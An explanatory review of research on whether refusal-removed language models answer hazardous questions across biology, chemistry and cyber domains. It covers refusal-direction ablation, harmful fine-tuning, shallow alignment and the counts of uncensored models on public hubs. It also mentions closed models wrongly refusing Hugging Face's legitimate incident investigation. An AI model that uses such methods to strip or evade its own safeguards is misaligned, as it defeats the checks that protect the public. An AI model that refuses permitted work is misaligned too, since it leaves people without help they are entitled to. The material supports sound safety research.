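# Does removing safety refusals make an AI model answer every hazardous question?

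## Refusals, hazard domains and capability tests

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a vast collection of text to produce text of their own. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Other people can undo that training, and many do. Researchers disagree about whether an altered model will answer questions in every dangerous subject or only in some, whether its answers will be correct, and whether correct answers would give a person more than a search engine already does.

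### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights or parameters. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information, such as recipes, case law and organic chemistry. In post-training, developers shape how the model uses that information. One method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

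A model refuses a request when it declines to answer because it was trained to treat the request as harmful. Its compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers. Safety training uses both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company fine-tunes the model on sample responses that include reasoning about the refusal policy, then applies reinforcement learning on a mix of harmless and harmful queries so that the model learns which to refuse. xAI wants the model to refuse when a user clearly intends to break the law, but not when a question is merely sensitive or controversial.

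SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models from ten developers and found that their behaviour on hazardous biology prompts varied by more than 90 percentage points. Some of the models date back to 2022, so age probably accounts for some of the spread.

Whether a model answers also depends on how the request looks. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says that older training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. That works for plainly harmful requests but badly for dual-use ones, where an innocent person and a malicious one might type the same words. OpenAI's example is a question about setting off fireworks. With GPT-5, the company began training models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, which may be a partial one. In the controlled experiments of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*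 (2025), the newer training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on plainly benign or malicious ones. It also makes compliance harder to count, because a response can decline the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest.

Safety training leaves most of the base model's knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' earlier description of fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that persist. Refusals can also arise without safety training. According to *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, some base models often refused harmful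 requests after tuning only on harmless mathematics conversations.

### Filters around the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can also include filters, which are separate components that check what the user types or what the model produces and block harmful material. The *Claude Opus 5 System Card*, which Anthropic published with its model, lists such filters among the protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with controls on who may have an exemption and security against theft of the weights.

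Refusal happens inside the model as it writes its answer. A filter is outside the model and can block a hazardous exchange even if the model never refuses anything. The two can look the same to a user.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can run and alter it. Any refusals added by safety training come with the downloaded weights, but a filter is separate software that users don't have to switch on, even if the developer supplies it. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for a user who holds the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise says that guard models, which screen inputs and outputs, help in a running service but cannot stop anyone from changing the weights. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* therefore requires a safeguard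 for an open-weight model to be in the weights themselves.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds. A developer can keep dangerous capabilities out of the model, train it to refuse, control it from outside with filters and similar tools, or restrict who may use it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control the model from outside or restrict who uses it.

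A model's refusals are encoded in its weights, so they come with every copy, but anyone who has a copy can alter them. The developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of the leading models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by less than a year.

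### Hazard domains and altered models

A hazard domain is a class of dangerous subject, usually biology, chemistry or cyberattack. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's agreements with the major developers on testing before release cover the same three. Not all developers divide the domains the same way. In *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability as one category and cybersecurity as another. The most common test of knowledge in this field, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards, with a separate score for each domain.

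The distinctions between hazard domains matter because someone may alter a model with only one domain in mind. Transfer occurs when a change trained into a model in one domain also appears in a domain that the training left out.

A refusal-removed model is one that someone has altered after its safety training so that it no longer refuses. Some people do this by fine-tuning, and others by editing the weights directly, which is popularly called "abliteration". Such models are easy to find. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted more than 29,000 entries advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The narrower search term "abliterated" returns more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

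Not all of their users are malicious. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because advanced closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and refused to help. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, though the effect is not automatic. In the control runs of *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, models fine-tuned on such data still refused most harmful requests.

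A helpful-only model is a version that a developer trains to comply with all requests and uses internally for testing. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 5, including a helpful-only version. Helpful-only models can still refuse requests. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, often refused harmful prompts.

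### Four questions in one word

To call a hazardous question "answerable" by some model can mean four things:

1. Will the model answer? This is a matter of willingness, and the compliance rate measures it.
2. Does the model know? The relevant information must be in the weights, and a test such as WMDP samples it.
3. Is the answer correct and usable? Someone competent has to grade it, or someone has to try it.
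4. Does the answer add anything to what a search engine gives? The measure here is uplift: how much better people do a task with a model than with the comparison resources alone, usually the internet.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse questions about repairing antique clocks. A hobbyist removes the refusals and asks why his grandmother's mantel clock stops after an hour. The model now answers, giving twelve steps without hedging. But its training text contained almost nothing about clocks, and it does no better than guessing on a quiz about clock parts. The fourth step is to tighten a spring that this clock does not have. He follows the other steps, and the clock still stops. His neighbour, who has the same clock and only a search engine, finds the maker's manual in ten minutes and uses it to fix hers.

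A model might also name every part correctly but put the steps in an order that jams the movement. Or it might reproduce the manual accurately, which would give no extra help to anyone who could have found the manual.

Published figures often measure only one of the four. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, CBS News reported. The abliterated models failed every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 after abliteration. That is a large change in willingness, but the organisation says the score reflects only whether a model supplies what the user requested, not whether anyone could carry out the instructions.

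Dombrowski and colleagues measured willingness and knowledge separately in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They measured willingness by how often the models complied with open-ended dangerous requests, and knowledge by scores on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while versions with the safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Scores on the biology part of WMDP ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change them, which suggests that, at least in these models, safety training had reduced willingness to answer but not knowledge.

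The researchers estimate the danger by multiplying the two figures, which gives a rough guide. WMDP offers four options per question, so a model that complied with everything and guessed at random would score 0.25, while most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05. The researchers note that the product will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the test. It also does not measure whether a written answer would work in practice or whether the reader could have found it elsewhere.

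### What capability tests are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Anthropic compares each new model with thresholds it set in advance. A model meets one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The tests are meant to measure the best performance a model can give, so they depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out that performance. For each test, Anthropic reports the highest score that any version of Opus 5 reached.

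Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test with images, where human experts averaged 0.221, but Anthropic still writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It applies the stricter protections as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several other developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons.

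Tests of an open-weight model should also cover the modified versions that others will make of it, but few developers run such tests. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed a set of evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all of them, and most met none.

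Tests that only put questions to a model cannot measure uplift. Measuring it requires human participants, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such "uplift studies" among its priorities for biological and chemical security. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one study in which Anthropic gave one group the internet and another the internet plus a Claude model without safeguards. Marginal risk is a broader concept that covers the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible. Information is only part of that risk, and Guerra, in the RAND interview, calls getting it out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

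Research on refusal-removed models includes four positions, and a person can hold more than one because they concern different questions. The first is that refusal is a single mechanism common to all subjects, visible in the refusal direction (the difference between a model's average internal activity on requests it refuses and on requests it answers). If so, a model altered to stop refusing in one hazard domain will also answer in the others. The second, a rival to the first, is that training ties refusal partly to particular subjects, so a change made in one domain can leave refusals in another. The third is that an altered model may answer anything but may still lack the information or get the answer wrong. The fourth, which focuses on marginal risk, is that even a correct answer matters only as far as it lets someone do what they couldn't do with the internet and existing tools.

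## The case that refusal is one shared mechanism

If refusal is a single mechanism, the same internal step determines whether a model answers a question about pathogens, toxic chemicals or software flaws, even if its knowledge of each is quite separate. Most of the evidence for a single mechanism comes from research on what happens inside a model when it refuses, and on which parts of an answer safety training changes.

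### The refusal direction

The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in that space. Earlier work had found directions for truth, sentiment and humour. Arditi and colleagues looked for one that controls refusal.

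They gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. The refusal direction, r, is the difference between two averages:

r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation on the harmful instructions and ν is the average on the harmless ones. Subtracting ν from μ cancels whatever the two averages have in common. If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), then r would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

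Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The developers had used different methods of safety training. The researchers altered each model so that it could no longer represent the refusal direction. Before the change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Afterward they refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier marked many of their answers as unsafe.

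Removing the direction largely stopped these models from refusing requests. When the researchers instead added it to a model's activity, the model refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A smaller experiment suggests that some prompt-based attacks act on the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues took a string of text that defeats refusals in Qwen 1.8B and attached it to 128 harmful requests. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. They tried only one such string on one model.

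General ability hardly changed, which suggests that the altered models had not broken down. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, down from 79.9% before the change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 90.8%, down from 91.2%. Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B changed by more than the margin of error on such tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

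The Llama 2 models fit the theory less well. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, the altered Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The altered Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% with the developer's default standing instructions in place, and 61% to 80% without them. According to Arditi and colleagues, the wording of those instructions does not fully explain the gap. Something in Llama 2 could still produce refusals after the researchers removed the direction.

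This experiment also does not establish that refusals share one mechanism across hazard domains. The harmful instructions came from several public collections that mix many subjects, so the average may blend several overlapping directions. The experiment did not test whether a direction calculated from cyberattack requests alone would remove refusals about biology.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the missing evidence. The researchers calculated a separate refusal direction for each category of harmful request. In Qwen2 7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the directions for the other categories, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. That is very small in a space with thousands of dimensions.

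Similar directions are still distinct, though. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89, removing one leaves about 46% of the other's length. Only an experiment can show whether that remainder could trigger a refusal. The categories also included adult content and political campaigning, so they do not match the division into biology, chemistry and cyberattack.

### Recognising harm without refusing

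Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, the effect of removing it might not transfer fully from one subject to another, because a pathogen and a piece of malware are harmful for different reasons, and a model might represent those reasons differently. A signal that only means "decline this request" would not need to vary with the subject.

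Zhao and colleagues separated recognizing harm from refusing in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request, and again after the formatting markers that come between every request and its answer. They then examined the models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but after the markers they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that information about harm is present first, and that the signal to refuse forms at a point common to requests on every subject.

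In Llama 2, a harmfulness direction calculated from the activations at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues then needed a test that could distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one to a harmless request can make a model refuse. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", which means it had changed the model's assessment of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", because it mostly pushed the model towards words of refusal.

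Fine-tuning appears to affect refusal much more than the assessment of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the models began to comply with new ones too. The harm signal remained almost unchanged however many examples the researchers used. The refusal direction also survived in part. The researchers took the difference between activations on harmless requests and on harmful requests that the model now accepted, and adding this difference back could still cause refusals. Fine-tuning had apparently stopped harmful requests from triggering refusal without erasing the mechanism that produces it.

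A later experiment on programming found a similar separation. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. All three can write code, but only the Qwen model specialises in it. Their compliance with harmful requests in the cyber part of HarmBench rose from 8%, 25% and 31% to between 97% and 98%. The automated judge counted some answers as compliant that engaged with the request without supplying anything clearly dangerous, so the figures measure willingness more than usefulness.

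Tian and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish harmful cybersecurity requests from benign ones using only the model's activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would yield 0.5 and perfect separation 1. In the later layers of the fine-tuned models, the AUC stayed above 0.97. The curves before and after fine-tuning nearly overlapped.

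Models that answered almost all harmful requests thus still contained the information needed to identify them. But the researchers trained a new probe for each version of each model, and a new probe can find the information even if it has moved. In a wider set of five models, harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). This change is larger than the nearly constant signal in Zhao and colleagues' experiment would suggest. Tian and colleagues also report that 44% to 55% of the neurons they had linked to harmful requests became less active. This is weak evidence of damage, since a random change would make about half of them less active.

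The signal is also present while a model is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless exchanges become easier to tell apart inside the model as an answer gets longer. The difference is much clearer at the markers that normally open the model's turn, which the researchers insert, than in the words of the answer itself.

These findings support the view that refusal is one shared mechanism because they place the failure after the model's internal activity has distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects of fine-tuning in one area may spread to others because the areas share refusal signals, whereas harmfulness signals differ more by category. They leave testing this possible explanation to later work.

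### Safety training and the first words of an answer

The shared step may simply be the choice of how to begin an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest close to what the base model would write. They call this shallow safety alignment.

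A model's refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then supplied these openings to the base models, which had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

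Researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed at each point in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller later.

Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage models to refuse at the start of an answer, but not to stop once they have begun giving harmful help. People who write training examples rarely include answers that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to produce harmful text, so it is rarely penalized for doing so.

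The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two others:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If training lowers only the chance that a model opens harmfully, it will give fewer harmful answers but remain likely to continue harmfully after such an opening. Suppose a model opens harmfully 1% of the time and continues harmfully in 90% of those cases. It will give a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the first figure to 95% and leaves the second unchanged, the rate of harmful answers becomes 85.5%.

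The same calculation applies in every hazard domain. If one mechanism determines how the model opens its answers about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, fine-tuning on any one of these makes the model more likely to open by complying in all three, and nothing later in the answer stops it from complying in the other two.

This step assumes that the change is shared across subjects, which Qi and colleagues did not test. A change can be shallow, affecting only the first few words, and still differ by subject, because training could have taught the model to begin with "I cannot" separately for each one. Their published results are totals over the 11 categories, so they don't show whether all the categories failed together. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from the research on refusal directions.

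There is good evidence that fine-tuning acts through the opening of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few training updates, and the largest changes were in the first tokens. They also fine-tuned models on the same examples while keeping the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constraining later tokens much less. With this method, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma did so 1.9% of the time, compared with 81.6%. Tian and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of a response opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across their five models.

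But a response's opening words do not fully determine whether the model refuses. When Qi and colleagues forced Llama 2 to start with part of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in only 42% to 57% of cases, so safety training still had some effect after the first words. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on harmful cybersecurity examples, then examined 32 requests for which the model still gave a refusal opening a probability of at least 0.9. In 22 of them, it began to refuse but then supplied harmful content.

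Developers can also train for greater depth. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In the hardest version of the test, the model continued a harmful opening 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often less so than before. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Shallowness therefore depends on how a developer trains a model, so a theory built on it may hold for some models and not for others.

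### What to expect in an untouched domain

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to comply with cyberattack requests, using no examples from biology or chemistry. If refusal is one mechanism, compliance in biology and chemistry should rise almost as far as in cyberattack, and at about the same point in training. The model's activations should still distinguish harmful biology requests from harmless ones, but the model should answer both. If it complied with nearly every cyberattack request and still refused most harmful biology requests, the strong form of the view would be wrong. Behavioural tests of transfer can check this by measuring compliance in each domain. The view implies nothing about whether the answers would be correct.

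Two results point towards the prediction but do not confirm it. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on general harmful examples, and it then complied with 92% to 98% of the requests in three tests of malicious code. It complied more often than when they fine-tuned it on either of two collections of harmful code examples. They do not say whether they removed cybersecurity requests from the general examples, so the training may have covered some of the subject they tested.

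In the other result, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on summaries of everyday dialogues, which involve no hazard domain, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. One would expect this if ordinary training can disturb a shared refusal mechanism. But after the same training, Gemma 7B's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

This evidence comes from models smaller than the most capable ones, which limits how far it applies to them. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the papers by Zhao, Qi and Tian and their colleagues used models with between 3 and 8 billion. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models. Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama 3 and Qwen2 separated categories of harm more sharply than the older Llama 2, and they suggest that more capable models may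 draw finer distinctions. If more capable models also separated refusal by category, the evidence from small models would overstate how much of the refusal mechanism the domains share.

Safety training has also changed. OpenAI now trains models to give partial answers to some risky requests, and xAI includes reasoning about its refusal policy in the training examples. A model trained in these ways may not decide whether to refuse by starting its response with a stock phrase. It could still have one refusal mechanism, but researchers would have to look for it outside phrases like "I cannot".

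## The case that refusal is partly specific to each subject

Researchers who think refusal is partly specific to each subject accept most of the evidence for a shared mechanism. They agree that a model has a general signal to refuse, and that weakening it makes the model comply more often on every subject. But they think training also ties refusal to particular kinds of request, so the model can still refuse some of them after the general signal is gone.

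A simple sum shows how this could happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever a general signal, g, and a signal specific to the subject, s, add up to more than a threshold, t:

refuse if g + s > t

Suppose t is 5 and g is 4 for every harmful request. Suppose also that s is 2 for cyberattacks and 6 for biology, perhaps because the developer used more biology examples in safety training. The totals are 6 and 10, so the model refuses both kinds of request. Removing the general signal lowers the totals to 2 and 6, so the model answers questions about cyberattacks but still refuses those about biology. Anyone who tested it only on cyberattacks would conclude that it had stopped refusing altogether.

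Real models may not add signals in this way, but the view still requires specific signals that are strong enough to cause refusals without the general one and that differ between hazard domains.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Earlier work on the refusal direction had treated all safety refusals as one class. It had also ignored refusals that occur because the model lacks an ability, such as transcribing a recording, or because the user left out necessary information.

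The researchers collected 11 categories of request from four public tests. Six concern safety and content policy, including crime, hate speech and professional advice that a model is not qualified to give. Four are unrelated to safety: requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a human, incomplete requests, and questions with no definite answer. The eleventh category comes from a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

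Joad and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The gaps are not due to chance, because different samples of requests from the same category produced nearly identical directions, typically with similarities of 0.95 or more. At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction leaves 87% of the other's length. From the geometry alone, one would expect removing one kind of refusal to leave most of the others in place.

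The directions also fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for unclear or impossible requests. Those in the first group resembled one another more than they resembled those in the second. The directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.92.

The researchers then removed a single direction, derived from safety requests, from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They tested each model on 47 requests per category that Gemma had originally refused. These are the shares that each model still refused:

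| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix test) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| General safety (CoCoNot test) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Test of mistaken refusals | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
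| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |

Refusals fell sharply in most of the safety categories. Joad and colleagues report that the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. That range fits Gemma well, but Llama and Qwen refused far fewer of the incomplete requests.

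Llama's refusals did not collapse in one safety category, and it still refused 43% of the safety requests from CoCoNot. This is the experiment's closest result to the pockets of refusal expected under this view, but it amounts to about 20 requests in one model. The researchers also chose the requests based on Gemma's refusals, so the figures for Llama and Qwen don't show how far each model's own refusals fell.

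### Why both sides can claim the result

Those who believe in a single mechanism emphasize that most safety refusals disappeared together. They argue that a model refuses requests about pathogens, toxic chemicals and malware for broadly the same reason, so all three should behave like the safety categories and not like requests to transcribe a recording.

Experiments that add directions also support a shared mechanism. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the models' activity, and almost all of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen. At moderate strengths, the safety directions took effect sooner than the others, but the overall pattern was similar.

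The wording of Gemma's refusals changed most. They gave the model's own limitations as the reason with the direction for requests that treat it as human, and safety or ethics with the direction for professional advice.

To find out what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished refused requests from answered ones. Any two categories shared between 73% and 98% of their lists, depending on the pair and the layer (the stage of processing inside the model). They call this common part a reusable core and describe a longer tail of features specific to a particular subject or style of refusal. Their count of features common to all 11 lists must be wrong, because it is higher than the overlap between some pairs, but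 the pairwise figures alone show extensive sharing.

Some features do not fit neatly into either part. An AI labelling system described one of them as responding to "malware and doxxing requests" when it was given only examples about crime, but as responding to requests with missing material when it was given examples from every category.

Those who think refusal is partly specific to each subject can also cite an experiment by Joad and colleagues, who removed each category's direction in turn and tested the models on requests from all 11 categories. Removing any one direction undid at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 1% to 74%. They report that removing a direction based on a mixture of requests undid more refusals, with 81% undone in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

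A result in Gemma weakens this evidence that each category has its own mechanism. Removing the direction for professional advice undid no refusals, even though the test included requests for professional advice. If removing a direction has no effect in its own category, its lack of effect in other categories is not evidence about transfer.

The figures for the mixture are also weaker than they appear. According to the paper's appendix, they are the best results from several attempts, and the Qwen figure came from a single collection of requests. When the researchers drew evenly on all 11 categories and averaged over five samples, the direction undid 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen.

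It is also unclear whether the 11 directions reflect subjects. Joad and colleagues labelled the topic of every request and found that each of the 11 categories covered many topics. Politics and law appeared in all of them. Violence and weapons was the largest topic overall, at 12% of requests.

They then rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In one case, they turned safety requests into requests beyond the model's abilities and recalculated the direction. Adding this new direction to Gemma's activity raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 in 50 to 26 in 50. Four of six such rewritings changed Gemma's explanations as intended. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing.

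That conclusion weakens the case that refusal differs between hazardous subjects, because models decline requests about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks for the same reason, which is danger. If refusal varies by reason, a model may keep declining impossible requests after it has stopped declining dangerous ones.

### Several directions for one behaviour

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) had earlier challenged the idea of a single direction in a different way, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions that had the right effects, rather than subtracting one average from another. Removing the direction had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and the model's ordinary answers had to stay the same.

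They found whole regions of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They call these regions concept cones. Each cone has a set of basic directions, b₁ to bₙ, at right angles to one another, and contains every mixture of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the directions became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

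Several perpendicular directions could still be parts of one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the model's activations also pointed less strongly along a perpendicular direction in later layers, because each layer transforms and recombines what it receives. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer.

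Several refusal directions came close enough to this standard to count as independent. Each was less effective than the one found before it, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together undid more refusals than removing the ordinary refusal direction.

This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, but it does not show that different directions handle different subjects. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same set of target answers to search for all of the directions, which they acknowledge may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. The directions might be backups for one another, each able to cause refusals on any subject. That would make refusals harder to remove, but those that survived would be spread across all subjects instead of concentrated in one.

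### Category residuals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked directly for the subject-specific part of refusal. They used 11 categories of harm and three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had a similar topic and sentence form, but only one was harmful.

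The average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests gave a harm signal for each category, v. The same calculation on pairs from all the categories together gave a general harm signal. The researchers then subtracted from each category's signal whatever it shared with the general one:

u = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

Here ĝ is the general signal scaled to length 1, and v · ĝ is the amount of v that points in the same direction. The remainder, u, is the category residual. If activations had only two numbers, with ĝ = (1, 0) and v = (4, 3), the general part of v would be (4, 0) and the residual would be (0, 3).

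To test whether residuals carry information about harm, Park and colleagues added them to harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues had done with their harmfulness direction. The residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The remaining five, including malware, had little or no effect. The categories ranked in much the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

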